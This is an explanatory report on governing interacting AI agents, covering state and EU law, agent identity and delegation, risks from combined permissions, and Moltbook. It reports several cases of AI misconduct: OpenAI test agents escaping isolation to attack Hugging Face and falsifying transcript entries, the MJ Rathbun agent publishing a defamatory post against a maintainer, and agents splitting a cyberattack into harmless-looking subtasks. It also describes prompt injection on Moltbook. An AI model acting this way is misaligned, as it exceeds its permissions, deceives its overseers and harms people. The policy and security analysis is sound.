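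A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

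SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must address the danger that such a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. These provisions are relevant to the July attack because most of OpenAI's agents ran on a model that the company never intended to release. The duty to publish a transparency report would not have covered that model, because that duty begins only when a developer makes a model available to others.

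New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires published safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315's definitions and thresholds as close to those of the other two laws.

According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the main addition in Illinois is an annual audit by an independent outside party, which no other state requires. Audits begin in 2028. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could catch a fault like the one at OpenAI, where the people who restarted the tests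 never heard about the agents' messages. But the auditor would have to examine how the company runs its internal tests as well as its published framework.

None of the three laws gives duties to a company that merely deploys agents. Some American companies have sector regulators that could fill this gap, but federal agencies have so far not done so in their guidance on how banks should check the models they rely on. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that this guidance, issued in April 2026, leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope.

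### Which incidents companies must report

California requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's general deadline is 72 hours. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but shortens this to 24 when there is an imminent danger to life, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

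These deadlines matter only if an event meets the legal definition. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
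- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

The attack on Hugging Face, one of the most serious incidents yet involving AI agents, may not have triggered any duty to report under SB 53. Nobody reported an injury or damage on the scale of a billion dollars, which probably rules out the first three kinds of incident on this list. The fourth might apply, because some agents falsified entries in their transcripts during a test meant to provoke hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. But the known falsifications were small trials, and OpenAI could reasonably have argued that they did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

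Even if SB 53's reporting duty had applied, it would have done little for Hugging Face, because the law does not require a developer to notify a company attacked by its model. OpenAI would have had to report to the state within 15 days of discovering the incident, which it did a week after the attack ended. The state does not have to release such reports under public-records law. The report would only have needed to include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use of a model.

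The definitions are also hard to apply when an incident involves agents built on different developers' models. The law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model "did not materially contribute". Each developer must judge this for its own model, though it may have a record of only half of the exchange that led to the harm. Two developers could each conclude in good faith that the other's model was the main cause, and neither would report the incident.

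Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the EU duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems starts on the same dates as the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 and August 2028. It also says that models with systemic risk have a separate reporting template.

### Guidance from Singapore and Berkeley

Singapore's guidance focuses on the companies that the American laws leave out. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026).

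IMDA distinguishes more roles in the supply chain than the AI Act does: model developers, platform providers, tool providers, application developers, deployers and end users. It also recommends dividing responsibility inside the deploying organisation. PwC Singapore, for example, uses a system of three agents to draft reports. One person is responsible for whether the use is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain and monitor the system, and the staff who use a draft must check it.

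The May 2026 version added a discussion of multi-agent systems. It warns that agents may interpret the same request differently or work against each other, as when a customer-service agent grants refunds that a revenue-protection agent blocks. Pricing agents at competing companies might settle on higher prices although nobody told them to collude. Within one organisation, IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, that they share little memory, and that staff review changes to one agent for their effects on others. Structured messages might have prevented the bicycle maker's mistake, because a compulsory field for units would have exposed the switch from single levers to boxes of ten.

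IMDA relies on contracts to set duties between organisations. A deployer should settle obligations with its suppliers, ask for disclosures and logs, and narrow the agent's task or choose another product if the supplier can't provide them. This works best with a vendor that wants the deployer's business. The bicycle maker could write terms about agents into its supply contracts, but not with a supplier that its search subagent found an hour earlier. IMDA acknowledges that companies find it harder to test agents that cross organisational boundaries, especially when they cannot inspect the other organisation's system.

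Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity has published a profile that adapts the US government's voluntary AI risk management framework to agents. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) credits the profile with identifying real dangers, including collusion and false information that spreads through groups of agents. But it objects that the profile manages them with a structure made for single models, and that the proposed controls assume conditions that may not hold for such agents. Like Singapore's framework, the profile lists dangers for deployers to look for, but no authority can penalise a company for ignoring it.

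### Four companies and one mistaken order

Suppose the bicycle maker and its supplier are both in the EU, and the two agents have just agreed on 50,000 levers instead of 5,000. The table shows what the AI laws would require of each company. The middle columns compare the order with a case in which the bicycle maker uses the same software to rank job applicants after the high-risk rules take effect.

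| Company | EU duties for the lever order | EU duties if the software ranks applicants | US state duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Document the model, and manage systemic risk if the model poses it | The same, plus a written agreement with the high-risk system's provider | Framework and incident reports, if large enough |
| Software vendor | Make sure that people who deal with the agent know it is AI | All provider duties if it sold the software for this use; otherwise help the new provider, unless it had excluded the use | None |
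| Bicycle maker | None specific to this order | Deployer duties, and provider duties if it changed the purpose | None |
| Supplier | None specific to this order | None | None |

No duty in the table would have caught the mistaken order. The model company's documents describe the model in general, and the loss is far too small for the American laws to apply. No AI law requires the bicycle maker to report the error or the supplier to share its agent's log. Ordinary contract law may still determine who pays for the loss.

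In the recruitment case, the duties overlap. The model company may have to assess systemic risks, the provider must run a continuous risk-management process for the whole system, and the deployer must arrange human oversight. This overlap helps when one company misses something, but each company may also assume that another has checked. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands and argue that agents widen the existing knowledge gap between model developers and deployers.

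### Whether the existing roles are enough

The case for extending the current roles is fairly good within a supply chain. The draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system, and Article 25 moves the provider's duties to whoever changes a system's purpose. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand errors that come from interacting with people "or other systems", which could include another company's agent. A regulator would not need a new legal category to ask the provider of a recruitment agent whether it had tested the agent against misleading messages from a staffing agency's agent.

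*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when companies assemble agents from parts. Its example is a deployer that takes a freely available model, adds the software that makes it run in a loop, and connects it to a live database. The Act faces harder cases than this one, because the company has developed an AI system and put it into service under its own name, which seems to make it a provider as well as a deployer. Having both sets of duties may be burdensome, but it leaves little doubt about whom a regulator should contact.

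The more serious gap is between companies that neither supply nor modify each other's systems. The supplier did not sell its sales agent to the bicycle maker, so Article 25 requires no written agreement between them. Neither company rebranded or repurposed the other's agent. If a regulator treated the two agents as one system because of their joint effect, it would have to decide which company was the provider of a combination that nobody had built or put on the market. Gardhouse and colleagues trace this kind of difficulty to the Act's unstated assumptions that systems have clear boundaries when deployed and that human organisations hold clearly separate roles. The Commission's guidelines on the value chain could narrow the gap, but only if they address companies connected solely by their agents' messages.

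Some companies avoid the problem by preventing such exchanges. By default, the drug company MSD allows agents built into a vendor's software to work only within that vendor's own products, according to a case study published by IMDA. This keeps most interactions within systems that one vendor has tested and one contract covers. If the bicycle maker adopted the same rule, its purchasing agent could no longer negotiate with suppliers the company does not control, which is the agent's main use.

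## Linking an agent to a responsible person or organisation

Before a company lets its purchasing agent deal with unfamiliar suppliers, it needs a way to check whom the suppliers' agents represent. Any program can claim to be a manufacturer's sales agent. An agent ID is a verifiable record that links a running agent to its deployer, principal, permissions or model. Inspectors use an aircraft's tail number in a similar way, to look up that plane's maintenance and incident history. Agent IDs are not in general use, although companies already use many of the components needed to build them.

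### How an agent ID would work

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, define an ID as a container with two parts. The identifier is a unique string for one running copy of an AI system, and the attributes are facts about that copy, such as its deployer or past incidents. For the bicycle maker's purchasing agent, an ID could work as follows:

1. The bicycle maker's identity system registers the agent and creates a pair of linked digital keys. The agent's software keeps the private key secret, and the bicycle maker publishes the public key.
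2. The identity system writes a record containing the identifier, the agent's public key, the deployer's name, the agent's permissions and an expiry date. It signs the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
3. When the agent contacts the supplier, its software sends the record and signs the request with the private key.
4. The supplier's system uses the public keys to check both signatures. It also checks that the record has not expired and that the bicycle maker has not cancelled it.
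5. To cancel the ID, the bicycle maker marks it as revoked in a registry that other systems consult. If records last only an hour or so, it can simply stop renewing them.

A software vendor, an industry body or a government could also issue the ID. The supplier has to trust the issuer, because even a valid signature is of very little use if it comes from an unknown issuer.

Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of fraud that an ID system has to prevent. An attacker might alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and signatures protect against forgery. Misuse of a genuine ID is harder to prevent, because a thief who copies an agent's private key can sign as that agent until the organisation responsible for it notices and cancels the ID.

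A properly signed record can still be wrong. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card, its public safety document. An ID that linked to the card could have passed every check and still led the reader to outdated information. Revoking an agent's ID also stops only other systems from accepting its requests, and does not stop the agent from running.

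### Which model, which instance, whose agent and what authority

People often expect one ID to answer four separate questions. The table answers them for the subagent that negotiates with the supplier.

| Question | Example answer | Who can vouch for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is running? | A certain version of a commercial model | The company that runs the model | Which of its many customers is using it |
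| Which instance is it? | The copy started at 9:14 on Monday | Whoever runs the agent software | Who owns that copy |
| Who deployed it? | The bicycle maker | An issuer that has checked the company's identity | Whether the company approved this purchase |
| What may it do? | Order up to 5,000 levers from one supplier | The bicycle maker | Whether the order is sensible |

The supplier mostly needs to know who deployed the agent and what it is allowed to do, while an engineer looking for a fault needs to know the model and the instance. If an ID records only one of these details, people can easily assume that the others have been established too.

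Instances are hard to define because software is easy to copy. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) treats an instance as the running software and model plus its state, memory and history. It gives a copied agent its own ID with a link to its parent. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reloaded session should keep its old ID, because earlier incidents may help explain its behaviour. They point out that a user could avoid keeping the old ID by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

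Confirming the deployer's name requires a check outside the software. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "identity binding" for authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They distinguish it from certification, in which an auditor or another party vouches for a property of the agent, such as the tools it can reach. An ID can include both, and they can come from different issuers. For example, a chamber of commerce could confirm that the bicycle maker exists but would not know which tools its agent uses.

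### Delegated authority in the brake-lever order

Permissions become harder to check when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the purchasing manager allows the orchestrator to buy up to 5,000 brake levers by Friday for no more than €40,000. The orchestrator passes narrower permissions to the negotiating subagent, which may order from one named supplier, spend up to €38,000 and act until six that evening. The subagent may not delegate further.

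The negotiating subagent sends its order with the chain of grants attached. The supplier's system checks that the manager authorised the orchestrator, that the orchestrator authorised the subagent, and that neither grant has expired or been cancelled. It then checks that the order falls within the subagent's rights and that those rights are no broader than the orchestrator's.

These checks could have stopped the mistaken order for 50,000 levers. A limit of "5,000" might have failed, because the supplier's system was counting boxes of ten. The spending limit would have worked, because ten times as many levers at about the same price per lever would have cost roughly €380,000.

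But a supplier that can read the spending limit also knows the most the bicycle maker will pay, which weakens the bicycle maker's bargaining position. The supplier's system could instead query the bicycle maker's system about whether this particular order is allowed and receive only a yes or no. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes AuthZen, a specification that standardises such queries to an external decision system.

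Other parts of the chain are less mature. OAuth 2.0, the most common standard for giving software limited access to a service, issues temporary tokens. But Chan and colleagues argued in 2025 that such a token is tied to one service and cannot link subagents to the agent that created them. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to pass authorisation along a chain of people and agents, and to narrow the rights granted at each handover. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that no technical standard yet covers a delegation from start to finish.

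### Shared keys and borrowed logins

Many companies skip this and give an agent whatever login is available. If the bicycle maker's three subagents use the same API key, a secret string that gives software access to a service, the supplier's log shows the same customer for every request, so nobody can tell from it whether the negotiator or the certificate checker placed an order. The bicycle maker also can't cancel one subagent's access without cutting off the other two.

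When an agent uses a person's login, the log names somebody who may have done nothing. If the agent signs in as the purchasing manager and orders 50,000 levers, the supplier's log shows the manager ordering them. The manager may truthfully deny placing the order, but the supplier can't tell from the log whether the denial is true.

NIST says people commonly share personal and company logins with agents. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. It also warns that an ordinary API key does not prove identity, since anyone who obtains the key can use it, and that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. One remedy is to tie a token to a private key, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

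Asking a person to approve every step is a weak substitute for narrow permissions. NIST points out that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. An approval in the log is then little evidence that a person considered the step.

### NIST's project and the protocols in use

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is trying to adapt existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how companies should identify agents, prove their authority and cancel their keys. They also asked whether an agent's identity details should last or change with each task. The protocols they are considering include:

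- OAuth 2.0 and its planned successor, OAuth 2.1, which control what software may access;
- OpenID Connect, which adds a standard way to confirm who is logging in;
- SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity;
- SCIM, which creates, updates and removes identities across several systems;
- the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and relies on OAuth for permissions.

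Most of these tools predate AI agents, and companies already use them for other software. A company that runs all its own agents could therefore give each its own identity now. The tools are less useful for the brake-lever order, because the bicycle maker and the supplier would first have to agree on which issuers to trust and what the permissions mean.

NIST has left the harder case, outside agents from untrusted sources, for later. Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside enterprises. NIST acknowledges in its post that businesses dealing with consumers' agents have little control over those agents' identities and may struggle to tell an agent from a person. The FIDO Alliance, a body that sets login standards, is in the early stages of looking at ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user.

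Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the February paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now offers a summary of the responses and still invites comments. The project is due to end in a practice guide with worked examples, which companies would not have to follow.

Other groups want standards that apply across companies. Reid and colleagues say the controls they recommend depend on infrastructure that does not yet exist, including agent identity standards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026, calls for standardised agent IDs and registries of models.

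### What agent products disclose

Few agent products give websites a reliable way to recognise them. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, seven publish both their internet address ranges and a stable user-agent string, the label that software sends to a website to identify itself. The label alone proves little because any program can copy it. Six agents use labels like the Chrome browser's and connect from home or local internet addresses, so their traffic resembles a person's.

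Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from that product. This improves on a label, but the signature doesn't identify the customer who sent the agent or show what the customer allowed it to do.

Tools for connecting agents have spread faster than tools for identifying them. Twenty of the 30 products support MCP, and six, all for businesses, support a protocol for messages between agents. Some developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because websites could block agents that are identified. The maker of Browser Use advertises that the product gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent.

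Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents' behaviour. Their findings stop at the end of 2025, and products may have improved since then, but the 2025 edition is still the current one on the AI Agent Index website.

### The search for the operator of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteer maintainers, saw that the code came from an AI agent and closed the proposal, citing a rule that contributions must come from people. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the post to 11 February.

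The agent had a name, MJ Rathbun, a blog and a long public record of its work, but none of these led to its owner. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's post on The Shamblog, describes his search. Robert Lehmann showed him how to extract the agent's account activity, and he found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours in. This was good evidence that software was running the account, but it did not show whose software it was. The agent's comments were no help either. In one, it described instructions from its operator but also stated that it had deployed itself.

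Shambaugh then asked everyone who used OpenClaw, the freely available software behind the agent, to check whether this agent was theirs. He let the owner stay anonymous but asked them to prove they controlled the agent by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This was the same proof of possession that an agent ID provides, but Shambaugh improvised it after the harm had occurred.

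The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which reproduces part of Shambaugh's follow-up, adds that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The agent used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

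By 21 February the operator had deleted the virtual machine and the server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026). The AI Incident Database still lists the deployer as unknown. Shambaugh got an explanation because the operator chose to write to him, but he did not get a name. GitHub or the server company may have held contact details, but he would probably have needed their cooperation or a court order to get them.

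An ID from a model company would have been little help in this case because the operator kept switching models. If GitHub had held a verified contact for each agent account, the search for the operator could have been considerably shorter. Shambaugh called for rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners, and for platforms to be required to enforce them.

### Objections to agent IDs

A permanent ID could expose the person behind an agent even if it contains no name. Websites could track the ID across services, much as they track people with cookies, and infer the owner's habits from the agent's tasks. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that businesses could also use records of this activity to rank users and unfairly deny some of them service. If the records leaked, attackers could learn which agents were worth targeting and which sites those agents visited.

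One reply to the privacy objection to agent IDs is to disclose less about the owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only for a purpose such as legal action, or confirm only that a real person is behind the agent. A company could also issue a new identifier for each task. This would make tracking harder, but it would also make it harder for two victims to discover that the same agent had harmed them both, unless the intermediary kept a record linking the identifiers. The intermediary's database would be a target for hackers and overreaching governments, so the privacy objection justifies limiting where IDs are required.

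Linking agents to people could also threaten anonymous speech. Someone exposing wrongdoing at work might use an agent to publish documents, and an ID traceable to them could get them fired. Chan and colleagues accepted in 2025 that identity binding won't suit every use of agents. In 2024 they suggested concentrating on services with a direct effect on the world, such as large payments and contact with people. That would cover the brake-lever order. MJ Rathbun is a harder case because its harmful act was a blog post, and any rule strict enough to reveal its operator to everyone could also reveal the whistleblower. Confidential binding, with a court deciding when to release the name, would treat the two cases differently, but only if courts are careful and reasonably quick.

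A company that issues most agent IDs could shut a competitor's agents out of the market by refusing or cancelling their IDs. Issuers could also be careless. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often skipped checks it claimed to make, and one study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Chan and colleagues propose outside oversight of certifiers and openness about how they work.

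Another option is to do without a central issuer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours decentralised identifiers, which an agent's owner can generate cryptographically and which are unique without a central provider. Nobody can then refuse an owner an identifier, but an owner could create a thousand of them, and each shows only that the same key is being used again. If the supplier wants to know that the key belongs to the bicycle maker, somebody the supplier trusts still has to confirm it.

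Openly downloadable models are difficult to cover because people can run them on their own computers, with no company in between to attach an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest giving such users IDs cheaply by following the example of Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the issue of security certificates for websites. Without something similar, an ID requirement would exclude hobbyists or push them towards large deployers. But offering IDs this way wouldn't bind anyone who wanted to stay hidden, so any obligation to have one would have to come from the services that agents use.

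Some agents carry no ID. An ID scheme would not have made OpenAI's test agents identify themselves when they broke into Hugging Face. For ordinary services, Chan and colleagues suggest slowing down agents without IDs or offering a faster channel to agents with them, while still letting in agents without IDs. Web browsers similarly helped to spread encrypted connections by warning users about sites that lacked them.

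This works only if a service can distinguish agents from people, which is difficult because some products imitate human browsing and tests such as CAPTCHAs are unreliable. People can also lend their ID to someone else or use it to buy goods for that person. Services that already identify every customer have an easier task. If the supplier ships only to verified business accounts, it knows whom to bill whether a person or an agent placed the order, but it must still check that an agent had permission to place the order.

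## Where a deployment ends

An agent ID can record what one agent may do, but an agent also gains abilities from the tools, files and other agents it encounters while working. A company that assesses risks before launch has to decide which of these belong to the system. Reid and colleagues point out that this boundary is hard to draw because the agents and the connections between them can change after launch.

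### Why the boundary moves

If the bicycle maker lists everything its purchasing system can reach at launch, that list goes out of date as soon as the system's agents find new suppliers or start new subagents.

An agent can pick up new tools while it runs. If the search subagent needs to compare prices, it may look in a public directory and connect to a comparison service that nobody at the company has examined. Another agent may have written that service. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on tool servers that use MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools. The share of these servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

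If the agents keep a memory between sessions, the system changes even when its parts stay the same. For example, a supplier's claim in March that its levers need no safety certificate may still be in the agents' memory in June and affect an order from somebody else. A test that started with an empty memory would not have covered that.

Shared storage connects agents that have no other link, and a single shared service was enough to defeat the isolation of OpenAI's test agents. Agents can also make new connections themselves. In the AI Village, a public experiment, the agents have built a public page where outside agents can contact them and have registered themselves in directories of agents.

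Finally, an agent built to deal with people may end up dealing with other agents. The bicycle maker could launch a customer-service agent that it tested only with people, and a customer could then send an AI browser to claim a refund. The company would now be running part of a multi-agent system without having changed anything. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can easily misclassify such systems as entirely under their own control.

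### How two harmless permissions combine

The bicycle maker has a warranty agent that may read customer records but cannot send email. It also has a newsletter agent that may send email but cannot open customer records. Both can read and write files in a shared workspace. A leak could then happen in three steps:

1. A manager asks the warranty agent to summarise complaints about loose brake levers. The agent reads 200 customer records and saves a summary in the workspace, including names, addresses and injuries.
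2. The newsletter agent, which is preparing a message to bicycle dealers, searches the workspace for recent material about brake levers and finds the summary.
3. The newsletter agent attaches the file and sends it to 300 dealers.

Both agents stayed within their permissions. The company had restricted access to the customer database but not to copies of its data, so together the agents could send customer records outside the company, though neither could alone. This can happen even if no one intends harm and the agents never message each other. An outsider could also cause it deliberately, for example by hiding instructions in a complaint that the warranty agent will read.

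In a related failure, which security specialists call the confused deputy, an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as approved. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action instead of trusting the request. That would not have prevented the leak, because the newsletter agent had authority to send email and nobody had asked it to do anything improper.

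An assessor who reviews the agents one at a time will probably approve both. The warranty agent handles sensitive data but cannot send it out, and the newsletter agent can send information out but has no sensitive data. Each finding is correct for that agent alone, but together the agents remove each other's limits and can leak the data. Averaging or adding their risk scores does not help, since neither score includes the risk of that leak.

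Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more. The company can more easily map where each agent can read and write, then look for paths from sensitive data to the outside. It still has to test the assembled system, and Reid and colleagues note that it must repeat the tests because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz give a more serious example of what separate tests can miss, in which agents considered safe proved capable of carrying out cyberattacks by sharing out sub-tasks that each looked harmless.

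Telling the agents to protect privacy is a weak safeguard. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks, despite explicit instructions not to. Newer models may do better, but a technical control does not depend on the model following instructions. For example, the warranty agent could work with placeholders instead of names, and separate software could insert the real names only when the recipient is entitled to see them.

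General-purpose agents also pose a difficulty for risk assessors, who normally approve a fixed list of activities. According to Reid and colleagues, many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. The usual solution is to narrow the agent's task until it fits the existing process. A company could instead approve each of the agent's plans, or widen its permissions gradually as it builds a good record. But a good record is weak evidence of what will happen when somebody connects a new agent to the same workspace.

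### The Gradient Institute's three settings

Reid and colleagues' framework classifies a system by the minimum governance its interacting agents share. Failures carry over from one setting to the next, so agents in an open setting can misunderstand each other in all the ways that agents inside one company can.

| Setting | New failures | Main controls | Who can apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | Misunderstood handoffs; errors and private data that pass between agents; subagents that keep running after their orchestrator stops | Fixed message formats, narrower permissions at each handoff, full logs, tests of the whole system | The deploying organisation |
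| Federated: several organisations share agreed rules | Terms that mean different things to each side; deceptive bargaining; collusion; overuse of shared resources; unstable markets; agents lured off the platform | Shared vocabulary, identities and logs; joint testing; usage limits; cooling-off periods | Each organisation for its own agents; the parties to the agreement or the platform for everything between them |
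| Open: no common authority | Fake identities; poisoned public tools; agents that gain control of shared infrastructure; agents that copy themselves; messages people cannot read | Narrow tasks and tools, distrust of every counterparty, signed tools, voluntary identity standards | Each organisation for its own agents; collective efforts for public infrastructure |

For each failure, the framework starts with a condition that makes it more likely, such as agents passing free text to each other. It then lists controls that prevent the failure, limit the damage, test other controls or provide the records and identities other controls need. It also describes how each setting affects four management tasks: tracing causes, authorising actions, overseeing agents and evaluating them. The deployer chooses the controls, since a failure that is tolerable in a meeting scheduler may be unacceptable in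 a payment system.

Even when one organisation controls all the agents, a simple handoff can go wrong. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on the request in plain text without a departure city. The booking agent treats the traveller as an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with compulsory fields for departure airport and cabin class would have made the booking agent stop and request the missing details. The company can introduce such a form without anyone else's agreement. Mix-ups like this are common. In one study that Reid and colleagues cite, poor coordination between agents accounted for about a third of failures in multi-agent systems.

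In the example for the federated setting, a company lets a procurement agent spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace. During a negotiation lasting several days, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. The company could have made the agent check again before committing. Once the deal is closed, the company cannot cancel it alone, because the seller may already have acted on it. The marketplace could provide a cooling-off period that binds both sides.

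Reputation is harder to establish in an open setting. Suppose the bicycle maker's agent looks up an unfamiliar supplier and finds hundreds of good reviews from other agents. One agent could have written all of them under different identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. The control is to link each identity to a verified principal, so that a reputation system can discount reviews from the same source. But no widely trusted body issues such identities, so the bicycle maker cannot apply this control itself, though it can limit how much its agent may spend with an unfamiliar supplier.

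Reid and colleagues give organisations two main ways to operate in the open setting. They can restrict an agent to a narrow job, such as answering questions from a product catalogue, or they can let a more capable agent use voluntary standards and public infrastructure to decide whom to trust. The infrastructure for the second approach is still immature. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents taking over or building shared infrastructure at scale, and they present this part of their account as an exploration of what could happen, not a forecast.

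The framework is more useful for classifying connections than for classifying whole companies. The bicycle maker's subagents are in a singular setting, its marketplace purchases are in a federated one, and a supplier it finds on the web is in an open one. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a new setting through its own deployment decisions. That fits the search for new suppliers, but not a customer who arrives using an AI browser. A company should therefore check its classification regularly, not just at launch.

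### What happened on Moltbook

OpenClaw, the freely available software behind the MJ Rathbun agent, brought agents with few restrictions to the general public in January 2026. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer, takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run commands and control a web browser. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) adds that these agents often need to load credentials for email, cloud services and local tools, and that they or their plug-ins may request far more access than a task requires.

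Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, launched for such agents in late January. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. It soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later put the number at over two million. Far fewer were active. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found 34,905 accounts that had written posts in the first 12 days. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents over a longer period.

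*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the site's database listed only about 17,000 human owners, one for every 88 registered agents. Anyone could register millions of agents with a short program, and the site did not check whether an "agent" was an AI at all. Reid and colleagues treat the ratio as some evidence of fabricated identities. It makes the number of registered agents a poor measure of independent participants, but one person may run many agents for legitimate reasons, and we can't tell from the ratio alone who wrote the posts.

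Wiz found the owner count because the database was open to the public. The site's founder said AI had written all of the site's code, and a key in that code gave anyone full access to the database because the usual restrictions were missing. Visitors could read 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys. An attacker could use an agent's token to post as that agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* says the tokens effectively serve as an agent's proof of identity, so their exposure also made it unclear who was behind any given post.

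Wiz contacted the site on the evening of 31 January, and the site fixed the last of the faults a little over three hours later. Until shortly before that, anyone could also rewrite existing posts, so an owner who had checked a post before letting an agent read it could not be sure that the post would stay the same. This was especially dangerous because agents may follow instructions hidden in the text they read, an attack known as prompt injection. An OpenClaw agent that read Moltbook and had access to its owner's email was therefore open to influence from anyone on the internet. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that found 506 prompt injection attempts on the site in 72 hours, though that figure does not show how many agents obeyed.

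Agents also leaked secrets without being attacked. Brach and colleagues found passwords, API keys and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in public posts and comments. Their software masked sensitive details in only 0.47% of the text fields, but the dataset contained more than two million comments, and one exposed key may be enough to empty an account.

### Which claims of autonomy failed

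Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to be developing a society of their own. They discussed their consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and appeared to be inventing a private language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) investigated how much of this began with people.

Li's method relies on the schedule that OpenClaw agents follow. They typically wake every four hours or more, check the site, decide whether to post and go dormant again. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, but an owner who tells it to post immediately will disrupt the pattern. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 counted as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts, 15.3% were autonomous by this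 measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were in between.

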